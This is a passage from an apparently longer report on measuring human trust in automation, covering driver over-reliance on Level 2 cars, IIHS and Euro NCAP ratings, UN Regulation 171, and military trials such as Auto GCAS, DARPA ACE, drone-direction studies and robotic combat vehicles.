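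The trust ratings fit this account. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. All 21 crashes came from the 46 drivers with high ratings, but high trust was not enough to cause a crash, since the other 25 avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association because drivers gave their ratings after the event. Those who had just hit the dummy car may have reported high trust to explain the crash, and those who had steered around it may have trusted the car less as a result.

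The experiments also had no group that drove by hand. Some people driving an ordinary car might also have hit an object that appeared three seconds ahead, so we cannot attribute all of the 28% to automation. A few of the drivers who crashed in Experiment 2 remarked that hitting something in a controlled test was probably not dangerous. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that the track, the passengers and the unrealistic dummy car limit how far the figure applies to public roads.

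Experiment 2 is also relevant to the problem that a person can be surprised by a first failure only once. Fifteen minutes before the bag appeared, the car had slowly drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers had done nothing. After that, none of them could still believe the car was faultless, yet five hit the bag. A failure of one kind may therefore do little to prepare people for another. If larger samples showed the same result, there would be a stronger case for testing each participant on several kinds of failure.

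Seventy-six drivers were enough to show that this arrangement was dangerous, but even if none had crashed, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would have been 3.9%.

### What a driver monitor can detect

A driver monitoring system usually combines a camera, which follows the driver's head or eyes, with a steering wheel sensor that registers touch or turning force. It can tell whether the driver is looking ahead and holding the wheel, but this may not distinguish a driver who is about to brake from one who is waiting for the car to brake. Of the nine drivers with hand reminders who crashed, seven had their hands on the wheel in the seconds before the crash, and a monitor that checks eyes and hands at that moment would have passed them.

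A driver's behaviour over a longer period may still give some indication of what they expect. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed recordings of the whole drive for 54 of the drivers. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, stared fixedly at its centre, or reacted slowly to attention reminders. An algorithm that combined all three patterns separated those who crashed from those who did not with very high accuracy, and it could run in real time in a car with an eye tracker. However, an algorithm built on 54 people can fit them closely and do much worse on others. It also detects behaviour that tends to accompany the wrong expectation, so it could miss a driver who watches the road well but believes that the car will stop.

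Another approach is to keep the person driving and use automation only as a backup. A group that included de Winter, of Delft University of Technology, tested this with 91 people in a driving simulator. Some supervised automation in the usual way. Others drove by hand while a monitor watched for distraction and handed control to the computer only when they needed it. This spares drivers long stretches of idle supervision. The designers proposed not telling drivers about the backup so that they would not come to rely on it, but people who owned such a car would presumably find out.

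### The IIHS safeguard ratings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, rates how well a Level 2 system keeps its driver involved. Its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) covers seven categories: driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures, automated lane changes, how cruise control resumes after a stop, cooperative steering, and safety features such as seat belts and emergency braking. IIHS weights the categories and combines them into an overall grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

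Testers try to defeat the safeguards. They cover the camera with black foil and try at least three times within 30 seconds to switch the system on. They drape cheesecloth over a baseball cap to hide the driver's face, hang an ankle weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and use a foam block the size of a smartphone. In one test, the driver faces forward but looks down at the centre of the steering wheel for up to 15 seconds to see whether the system detects it. Testers run nearly every test three times, by day, in good weather, on a flat, straight road.

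A tester at the wheel follows a script and announces each step aloud for the recording. This makes the tests repeatable and cheap to run, and the results show directly whether a safeguard responds to a known lapse. But a tester who knows that the camera is covered with foil has no false belief about the car. The protocol therefore measures how the monitor responds to inattention. It does not measure how a driver responds when the car fails.

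In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS tested 14 systems and rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). The acceptable system, Teammate on the Lexus LS, received a marginal grade for driver monitoring, according to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*. General Motors' Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were marginal overall. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta), both in software version 2023.7.10, were poor in five of the seven categories. Alexandra Mueller, who led the programme's development, said in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many vehicles did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or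 ready to take control.

Cooperative steering is the category most closely related to the problem of drivers expecting the car to steer for them. Some systems switch off lane centring whenever the driver turns the wheel, which discourages her from steering. Others let her adjust the car's path and then continue lane centring. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers using the second type of system are more inclined to take an active part in driving. A driver who is already steering has less reason to wait and see whether the car will, although this finding does not establish that such systems reduce crashes.

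### Euro NCAP's balance principle

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars their safety stars, publishes a separate grade for Level 2 systems. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) scores three parts out of 100. Vehicle assistance covers how well the car controls its speed and steering. Driver engagement covers how well the car informs, monitors and cooperates with the driver. Safety backup covers what happens when a sensor fails, the driver falls asleep or a collision is imminent. The total is:

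score = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement) + safety backup

A system needs 100 of the 200 points for Entry (the lowest grade), 120 for Moderate, 140 for Good and 160 for Very Good. Because the rating uses the minimum, a manufacturer gains nothing from a more capable system unless it also does more to keep the driver engaged. Three hypothetical cars show the effect.

| Car | Vehicle assistance | Driver engagement | Safety backup | Total | Grade |
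|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 80 | 140 | Good |
| B | 90 | 60 | 80 | 140 | Good |
| C | 90 | 85 | 80 | 165 | Very Good |

This is the only scoring rule here that accounts for the irony of automation, but it does so only partly. Car B is far more capable than car A but does no more to engage its driver, so by Bainbridge's reasoning its driver is more likely to stop expecting trouble. Yet the two cars get the same score. To reflect the added risk, the formula would have to subtract points when assistance exceeds engagement.

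The 100 points for driver engagement fall into four equal groups. The first, consumer information, deals with what buyers believe about the system. A name that includes "assist" earns ten points, a neutral name five, and a name with "auto" or "pilot" none. A system with "pilot" in its name can still earn the highest grade, because it loses only ten points. The other 15 points depend on accurate marketing, a quick-start guide and a clear handbook. Assessors inspect these materials but do not ask drivers what they understood. The drivers in Experiment 3 had far better preparation than a handbook offers, and 16 of the 60 still crashed.

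The second group, system status, covers whether the display always shows which functions are on. The third, driver monitoring, gives five points for detecting hands on the wheel, but none of these go to systems that rely only on turning force. It gives up to 20 more for detecting long glances away, repeated short ones and phone use. A four-point bonus, which counts toward the 20-point limit, goes to systems that lock the driver out for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. The last group, driving collaboration, uses measured steering movements to test how hard the driver must pull to avoid a pothole and whether the assistance then resumes.

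Manufacturers may let drivers look away for longer in assisted mode than in manual driving. A warning that normally comes after three seconds may come after 4.5, as long as the normal timing returns in at least one kind of critical situation, such as complex traffic. On the Volvo track, the lead car exposed the object about three seconds before impact, so a driver who looked away for that long could miss the whole event. Euro NCAP tests a similar manoeuvre, in which the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal an obstacle, but it scores the car's response and doesn't measure whether an ordinary driver would respond if the car did not.

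The manufacturer supplies a dossier on its monitoring system, and the laboratory spot-checks it. If the manufacturer claims to have other ways of keeping drivers engaged, the dossier must include evidence that they work. A surprise trial with ordinary drivers could provide this evidence, but the protocol does not require one for any grade. A car that scores below half marks on either driver monitoring or driving collaboration under this protocol also loses all its driver monitoring points in the main star rating.

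### UN Regulation 171

Unlike ratings, which influence buyers, approval rules determine which systems a manufacturer may sell. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect on 22 September 2024. It sets the conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems", its term for this kind of technology, but does not include a graded score.

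Regulation 171 originally required the driver to keep her hands on the wheel and the system to monitor whether she was looking at the road, with alarms after five seconds, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out*. At 130 km/h, a car covers 180 metres in five seconds. Earlier European rules covered only the hands, allowing 15 seconds off the wheel before a visual warning and 30 before an audible one, according to Pipkorn and colleagues. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for ensuring that drivers know what the system can do and do not overestimate it.

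That last duty addresses P_trust directly, and it is the hardest to check. Human-factors specialists raised the problem with rule-makers in September 2024, in a workshop paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* as "how does the driver know what the system can do?" A regulator can read a manufacturer's strategy, but checking whether it worked would mean asking drivers what they expect in particular situations and comparing their answers with how the system performs.

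The rules have since moved towards allowing more capable systems. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed amendments that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but would have to keep them on it elsewhere, including in towns. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). An April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would let systems omit reminders to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

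IIHS's principles, by contrast, state that the driver should initiate or confirm every automated lane change. A car can therefore lose marks in the United States for a feature that the amended UN rules permit. The Volvo results give rule-makers some support for allowing hands-off driving, since holding the wheel did not clearly help drivers avoid an object ahead. But Pipkorn and colleagues warn against extending this to other conflicts, such as a sudden swerve by the car, where a driver holding the wheel might correct the error by reflex. The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, in hands-off mode than when driving themselves. Drivers in hands-off mode had both automation and free hands, so the study cannot show which caused the delay.

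### Whether a better rating means fewer crashes

Pipkorn and colleagues cite three NTSB reports, from 2017 to 2019, on crashes of cars with supervised automation whose drivers had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods, the behaviour that the protocols aim to prevent. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while on a phone call or listening to music, until the car beeped and made the driver take over. Another found it hard to satisfy the hands-on-wheel check, which is meant to maintain supervision, without switching off Autopilot by accident.

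Tesla's recall of December 2023 was the largest attempt to fix such a safeguard after sale. It followed a long investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that began with collisions between Teslas on Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled nearly all its US cars with Autopilot and sent them a software update that made alerts more prominent and added further checks on the driver. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. That month the agency also began investigating Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system after fatal collisions with stationary vehicles.

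The Volvo drivers also hit a stationary object in the lane. Stricter alerts should help a driver who is looking at her phone, but they would do much less for one who sees the parked vehicle and expects the car to stop. Crash counts do not separate the two cases, so investigators would need video of the driver's face and, if she survived, her account of what she expected. The IIHS ratings do not show whether the recall helped either, because IIHS tested a version of Autopilot from before the remedy.

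IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* calls partial automation a convenience feature and finds no evidence that it makes driving safer. The first round of ratings could hardly show whether well-rated systems crash less than badly rated ones. Of the 14 systems, 11 received the lowest grade and none received the highest, so there was little variation in the ratings to compare with crash records.

Even with more variation, serious crashes would be too rare to compare easily. Victor and colleagues quote a Swedish figure of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 126 million kilometres of motorway driving. Suppose badly rated systems matched that rate and well-rated ones had 30% fewer such crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 crashes in the badly rated group and 105 in the other, which would take roughly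 19 billion kilometres of driving in each group with the system switched on. Minor crashes are more common and would require less driving, but the records of them are less complete. Software updates would also change the rated systems while the data were being collected.

Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. It publishes its own figures, in which cars on Autopilot travel farther between crashes than cars without it. This comparison is only fair if both groups drive on similar roads, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways. In the Swedish figures, serious crashes are about a third as frequent per kilometre on motorways as on all roads together, so the difference in roads alone could make Autopilot look much safer.

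CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, contributed to Regulation 171 and welcomed a definition that leaves the driver fully responsible for monitoring the road and the system. That definition settles who is to blame after a crash, but it does not make drivers any more likely to brake. Volvo's researchers concluded that manufacturers cannot completely rely on drivers to make up for what the automation misses. They recommended either building cars that do not need the driver as a fallback or making it unmistakable to drivers that they are the ones driving. Manufacturers are in the best position to test the second option, because their cars can record how far people drive with the system on, when they override it and what happened just before a crash.

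## Military pilots, vehicle crews and medics: measuring trust in trials

Armed forces know who will operate their machines, and can train those people for months, bring them to a test range and record what they do. Car makers can rarely do this with their customers. Military researchers have used this access to look for signs of trust in what operators do, where they look, how they talk and how fast their hearts beat while they share work with a machine. The clearest success involves a machine that takes control for only a few seconds.

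### Auto GCAS and the nuisance criterion

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), designed to prevent such crashes, entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014 after thirty years of development. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the flight path and checks it against the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot.

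Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are no use to an unconscious pilot. They also gave false warnings, and *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their aims: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. Simple arithmetic supports putting collision avoidance last. If a system prevents every crash while it is on, but one pilot in five switches it off, it prevents 80% of crashes. Auto GCAS's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before, and a system that did so would prevent more crashes than that if every pilot left it on.

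The team then had to find out what pilots would consider a nuisance. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the flight tests of 1997, a joint effort with Sweden. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so that testers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but this team defined it by time. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

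Pilots who pull up themselves leave a margin for turbulence, poor visibility and other uncertainties. If the aircraft is still heading for the ground within those last 1.5 seconds, the pilot is probably not going to act, so Auto GCAS may then take over. The engineers also used this figure to determine how accurate the system had to be. At 250 metres per second an aircraft covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds, and the errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery all had to fit within that distance.

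The Auto GCAS team measured when pilots pull up and based the machine's requirements on the measurement, whereas Boeing assumed how pilots would respond to MCAS. The test also avoids the sample-size problem from the first section, because it does not depend on surprise and the same pilot can repeat it many times. Since the recovery needs no help from the pilot, nobody has to predict how she will respond to it.

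Testing also changed the team's view of overrides. Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so at first they could override any recovery. But NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that in tests over varied terrain, even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the final research programme covered more than 141 flight hours and 1,600 automatic recoveries, and that its last flight included low-level runs to check for unwanted activations.

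Pilots still had to leave the Air Force's collision avoidance system on. Slides cleared for release in 2017 and published in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe fierce resistance from the pilot community, as well as four confirmed "saves". For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they did or did not trust the system. The absence of false alarms mattered most, but pilots also valued the reliability they had seen in tests and the recovery manoeuvre, which matched their own training. Two arrows on the head-up display, which move together as the system gets closer to activating, let them anticipate what it would do.

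The nuisance criterion therefore dealt well with under-reliance, but there is much less evidence on over-reliance. Lyons and his co-authors worried that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them do so by showing how close they were to the limit. Interviews about why pilots trust the system cannot show whether this happens. Comparing how low and how steeply the same pilots flew before and after the system arrived would be a better test. Test pilots are also unusual because watching the system recover the aircraft is part of their job. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) later studied trust among operational fighter pilots.

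### Air Combat Evolution: inferring trust from attention

Auto GCAS acts when the pilot does not. In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an AI flies the close-range manoeuvres of a dogfight while the pilot attends to the wider battle. Llorens, Hahn and colleagues, whose laboratory worked on the programme, wrote in *Future Defining Innovations* (2021) that the pilot needs a mental model of the autopilot good enough to call on it at the right time. Without one, the pilot may hand over the wrong fight and lose it, or never hand over and gain nothing from the autopilot.

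ACE's researchers did not want to rely only on what pilots said about their trust. Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a slide presentation by an Air Force colonel who had managed the programme, shows a method then under exploration:

1. The pilot flies in a semi-automated dogfight.
2. At the same time, she has a second job as mission commander.
3. An eye tracker in her helmet records how she divides her attention between the two.

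A pilot who trusts the AI should be able to concentrate on commanding the mission, while one who does not is likely to keep looking back at the dogfight. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports that ACE also used the pilots' interactions with the AI's controls as evidence of trust. These measures do not interrupt the pilot and can change from second to second, as her trust may.

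But gaze is not always a clear sign of trust. Nearly all the Volvo drivers who crashed were watching the road, so testers who took attention as a sign of distrust would have misjudged them. A pilot might watch the dogfight because it is interesting, or neglect it because the command task is hard. Even if gaze did reveal trust, testers would need to know how often the AI succeeds in each kind of fight to tell whether the pilot trusted it too much.

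Javorsek's slides report no trust results, and the programme's best-known results concern fighting skill. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The programme then moved to real aircraft, including VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force now calls the X-62A. The 5–0 score is evidence about P_auto and P_man, the AI's and the pilot's chances of success, at one task under one contest's rules, but not about P_trust, what a pilot expects of the AI when deciding whether to let it fly.

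For larger-scale testing, Javorsek proposed counting flight hours per disengagement (each time the human takes back control), just as self-driving car companies record miles per disengagement. This measures reliance, and it rises when the AI improves, but also when pilots stop noticing its mistakes. Javorsek cites an estimate that proving a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver would take 275 million miles, but air combat testing had only VISTA and a plan for two L-39 training jets.

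More flight hours are also of limited use if nothing goes wrong during them. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests, conducted from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They traced how trust changed over time, which a single simulator session cannot show. However, these trends come from normal operation, when over-reliance has no visible consequences.

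### Directing drones: comply, verify or reject

In a simulator, researchers can decide when the machine is wrong, so they know the right answers, which are often unavailable in flight tests. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people to direct drones in a simulation, where they had to find 20 survivors of a tornado in Houston and deliver water, food or medical supplies. Only five had experience as a pilot or sensor operator of uncrewed aircraft, so most were not the intended users of such a system.

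Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The system suggested flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good suggestions and poor ones, such as a route through smoke that could damage the drone. The researchers did not tell participants about the switching. They sorted responses into three kinds and took each as a sign of a level of trust:

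- **Comply:** accept a suggestion without looking at it (high trust).
- **Verify:** look at the route before accepting or rejecting it (moderately low trust).
- **Reject:** dismiss it without looking (very low trust).

Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, whenever it changed or a prompt appeared. This gave the researchers a rating close in time to each decision, which a questionnaire at the end of a mission cannot provide.

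Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions. They rejected 96 sets without reading them and accepted only 23 unread. Blind acceptance was more common at higher trust ratings, but that pattern rests on only 23 cases spread over five levels of trust, from a group of 28 people who each made many decisions. The researchers thought the workload was too low to force participants to choose between checking suggestions and doing other work.

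Checking was also sensible, since about half the suggestions were poor and participants could spot them by looking at the map. Those who looked accepted good routes much more often than poor ones. So checking need not indicate a troubling lack of trust, and could equally indicate that people had understood the system. Their trust ratings differed less between good and poor suggestions, averaging 2.98 and 2.66 respectively on a five-point scale in the first three minutes of a mission. In the terms of the first section, this is low resolution. The researchers also found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and mission success.

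Two years later, Scielzo and Lin used the rating scale in an F-16 simulator with 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 novices. Each participant used a tablet in the cockpit to direct four uncrewed aircraft, of the kind the Air Force calls collaborative combat aircraft, against enemy air defences. Each mission had five suspected radar sites, some of them decoys. The tablet combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for each site, and participants had orders to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The score could be wrong. Participants could inspect each aircraft's readings before deciding, and afterwards they received a report on whether they had been right.

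Here trust followed the quality of the advice more closely. It averaged 3.82 in the two missions the researchers classed as good and 2.37 in the two they classed as bad. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more sites correctly in the good missions. The trust ratings agreed fairly well with a longer questionnaire given after each mission (a correlation of 0.59), but were again not significantly related to performance.

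The researchers concluded that the first few recommendations anchored trust for the whole mission, but their design cannot establish this. According to their text, one mission began with three bad recommendations and ended with two good ones, while another began with three good and ended with two bad. The second mission therefore had both a better start and more good advice in total, and either could explain the higher trust. Their summary of the design gives different sequences of good and bad advice for two of the missions.

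Both teams collected physiological data. The 2023 team recorded eye movements, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance but left the analysis out of its paper. According to Scielzo and Lin, other researchers later combined that study's trust ratings and gaze patterns in a preliminary model that classified trust accurately. The 2025 team lost much of its wristband data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal, and only the pilots' heart rates were usable.

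Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after each report with heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. On a logarithmic scale, the averages were −0.03 and −0.01, with standard deviations of about 0.28. If these are natural logarithms, the difference is about 2%, or less than two beats a minute at a heart rate of 80. The comparison also pooled reports that confirmed a pilot's decision with reports that contradicted it, although the first should raise trust and the second lower it. Heart rate may respond to any important news, so to show that it tracks trust, researchers would have to find that it differs between the two kinds of report.

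For now, recording whether people comply with advice, verify it or reject it is more useful than measuring their pulse, because researchers can compare each response with the quality of the advice. They can count how often someone accepts a bad route or rejects a good one, but they need another measure to interpret a pulse.

People who operate several machines also need to judge how far to trust each one. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment by Lyons in which fighter pilots worked with a group of drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone added to the pilots' mental workload, but their distrust of it did not spread to the reliable drones. This suggests that trained operators can distrust one machine in a group without losing trust in the rest. Lyons said that this single study needs to be replicated.

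### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

The US Army tested similar ideas with live ammunition. In 2020, at Fort Carson in Colorado, soldiers sat inside modified armoured vehicles and controlled armed, uncrewed ones that could partly drive themselves. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight operated the robotic vehicles or fired their guns, and four worked in the crewed vehicles. All 12 trained in simulators and then on the real vehicles.

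Examiners scored the four robotic-vehicle crews with the Army's existing gunnery standards, which depend largely on how quickly a crew engages its targets. A crew needs at least 70 points out of 100 to qualify in an engagement. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements with reported scores. The least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures, and the other three crews did well.

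The questionnaires gave a very different picture. Soldiers rated the robotic vehicle from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| Role | Intelligent | Safe | Trustworthy | Autonomous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2.14 | 1.86 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| Gunner | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.50 | 2.00 |

The soldiers also did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new functions, despite substantial training. The good gunnery scores are therefore mostly evidence of the soldiers' own skill. If a crew can qualify without using the autonomy, qualifying does not validate the autonomy or the crew's ability to supervise it. To test the crew and the autonomy together, evaluators would need to record which functions were on during each engagement and compare results with and without them.

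Brewer and colleagues suggest that the soldiers held back because the technology was completely new to them and still early in its development. Both explanations are plausible, but they call for different remedies. If the soldiers held back because the technology was new to them, they should use the autonomy more after another month with the same vehicles. If they held back because it was underdeveloped, more practice would not help until engineers improved the vehicles, and might even confirm the soldiers' doubts.

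The trial provides some evidence that the technology was immature. The displays had technical faults, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability, and the vehicles' speed was limited in autonomous mode. If a soldier drives by hand because it is faster and more dependable, she is relying on the autonomy correctly and her low trust is calibrated. Raising that trust would make the team perform worse. Calling her choice under-reliance would require evidence that the autonomy did some task better than she did, which the published results do not provide.

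The ratings may not be independent. Gunners gave the vehicle's self-driving low marks although they did not use it themselves, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners had picked up the operators' opinion. If so, the eight questionnaires from four two-person crews contain less information than eight independent ones would.

The researchers also transcribed four gunnery runs and had software count the kinds of words the crews used. Perception words, such as "look" and "saw", made up about 6 to 8% of the talk in most runs, compared with about 2.7% in ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run they made up about 4%. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words could indicate how well a team is working, and perhaps how much its members trust the system. With only four runs, this remains a hypothesis. A crew that finds more targets has more to say about what it sees, so the words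 may be a result of good shooting. The counts also don't distinguish trust in the machine from trust in the other soldier.

### In the Moment: delegating when no answer is correct

In every case so far, someone could in principle determine whether the machine was right, for example by checking whether the aircraft cleared the ground or whether the radar site was a decoy. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies decisions in which experts may disagree and there is no correct answer. Its test case is triage, where a medic with too many casualties has to decide whom to treat first.

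Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), working with DARPA and using its methods, ran trials in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the procedure:

1. Participants worked through scenarios at a desk, which showed how much weight each of them gave to four things: whether a casualty was an attacker or a victim, the quality of life that a casualty could expect, its length, and whether the casualty came from a military background like their own.
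2. They then faced a simulated mass-casualty event in virtual reality.
3. An AI imitated the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities were either close to the participant's own or different from them.
4. Participants reviewed those decisions and chose whether they would delegate to that "medic". Only afterwards did they learn that it was an AI.

If people delegate more often to the medic who shares their priorities, this kind of alignment affects reliance. Participants are not told about the AI, so their opinions of AI in general cannot influence the choice. This also makes the result less applicable to real use, where medics will know what they are delegating to. Dstl has described what it expects the trials to contribute but has not given results or the number of participants.

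Willingness to delegate is a form of reliance, and it doesn't show whether the reliance is justified. With no correct answer, P_auto has no obvious value, so the definition of calibrated trust from the first section does not apply as it stands. Researchers could adapt it by counting a decision as a success if the medic would have made the same one herself with time to think. Suppose she expects the AI to match her in 90% of cases, but it does so in only 60%. Because people are inconsistent, she might repeat only 80% of her own choices if given the same cases a month later. Then P_trust is 90%, P_man is 80% and P_auto is 60%, the order that defines over-trust. This would be practical to measure, since participants would only have to predict the AI's next decision and then decide the same case themselves.

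This definition is weak because it makes the medic the standard, so an AI that copied her prejudices would score well. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to set the order of treatment. A system that put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded enemy could match its user perfectly and still break that rule. A medic may also delegate to a system because she likes its priorities and overlook that it is poor at recognising internal bleeding, which is a matter of fact. A trial could check for this by giving some of the aligned AIs poor clinical skills and seeing whether medics still delegated to them.

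### The US Air Force in 2026

The Air Force will soon have many more machines for its pilots to supervise. It awarded contracts for collaborative combat aircraft to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 and wants more than 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (2026). In its DASH experiments, it has also tried out AI for planning battles.

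Much of the public discussion assumes that the Air Force needs more trust in AI. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that an executive of Epirus, which makes counter-drone weapons, spoke at an Air Force conference about building airmen's trust in their systems. He considers that trust crucial when incoming drones leave airmen only seconds to react, and he wants people eventually to start the process and then step out of it. Companies that sell such systems have an interest in increasing trust, but operators' discomfort can be well founded, as it was for the soldiers at Fort Carson.

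Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, stated the condition more carefully in Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). He said that once an AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, and the service can be confident of this, "let the AI do it". This requires P_auto to exceed P_man, and he added that the machine should be better than people at their best. He gave the example of his flight in an F-16 controlled by an AI. The AI performed as well as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft and reliably pulled up whenever the two reached their minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of manoeuvre, but not much evidence about choosing targets.

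Kendall also argued that simulations and exercises will be central to trust between operators and uncrewed aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). He suggested using intensive simulation to monitor how operators use the AI and whether their interventions are necessary. A simulator can replay a moment without the intervention to show what the AI would have done, so testers could count needless overrides and AI mistakes that operators let pass. These counts would be only as accurate as the simulator, and Javorsek had warned that testers must expect simulation and reality to differ.

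## The Pentagon's search for a standard measure of calibrated trust

The trials in the previous section measured trust with different rating scales, eye trackers and heart-rate monitors, so their results are hard to compare. The US Department of Defense has wanted a common measure for at least a decade. In 2015, participants in a Pentagon workshop on testing autonomous systems asked for measures of trust and of human-machine interaction, and in 2019 participants in another workshop listed the testing of human-system teaming among ten open challenges. In January 2021, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) brought together specialists in the operational testing of AI. According to ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), they thought the greatest challenge was that developers did not consider the human element enough.

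Policymakers were making trust a goal while testers were asking for a way to measure it. The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentioned trust 132 times, applying the word to users, managers, the public, hardware and networks. The second tenet of the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy is "warfighter trust," which the strategy aims to ensure through training, testing, monitoring and user feedback. But ensuring trust differs from calibrating it, because distrust can be justified, as it was at Fort Carson.

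### The center set up in 2023

The Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. The university's April 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, stated that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. CaTE's task was to develop such standards, along with methods for gathering evidence that a system is safe and reliable before troops receive it.

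The center began as a pilot with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, wanted it to bring researchers and testers together and provide standards for industry. She planned to start with tabletop exercises and use the results to design simulations. She also expected troops' trust in the machines to evolve as they trained with them. It may well do so, but troops could come to trust a machine too much if it fails less often in training than it will in service.

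The Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, part of the Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, had to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled armaments. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events and began to build its own questionnaire.

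### How researchers build a trust questionnaire

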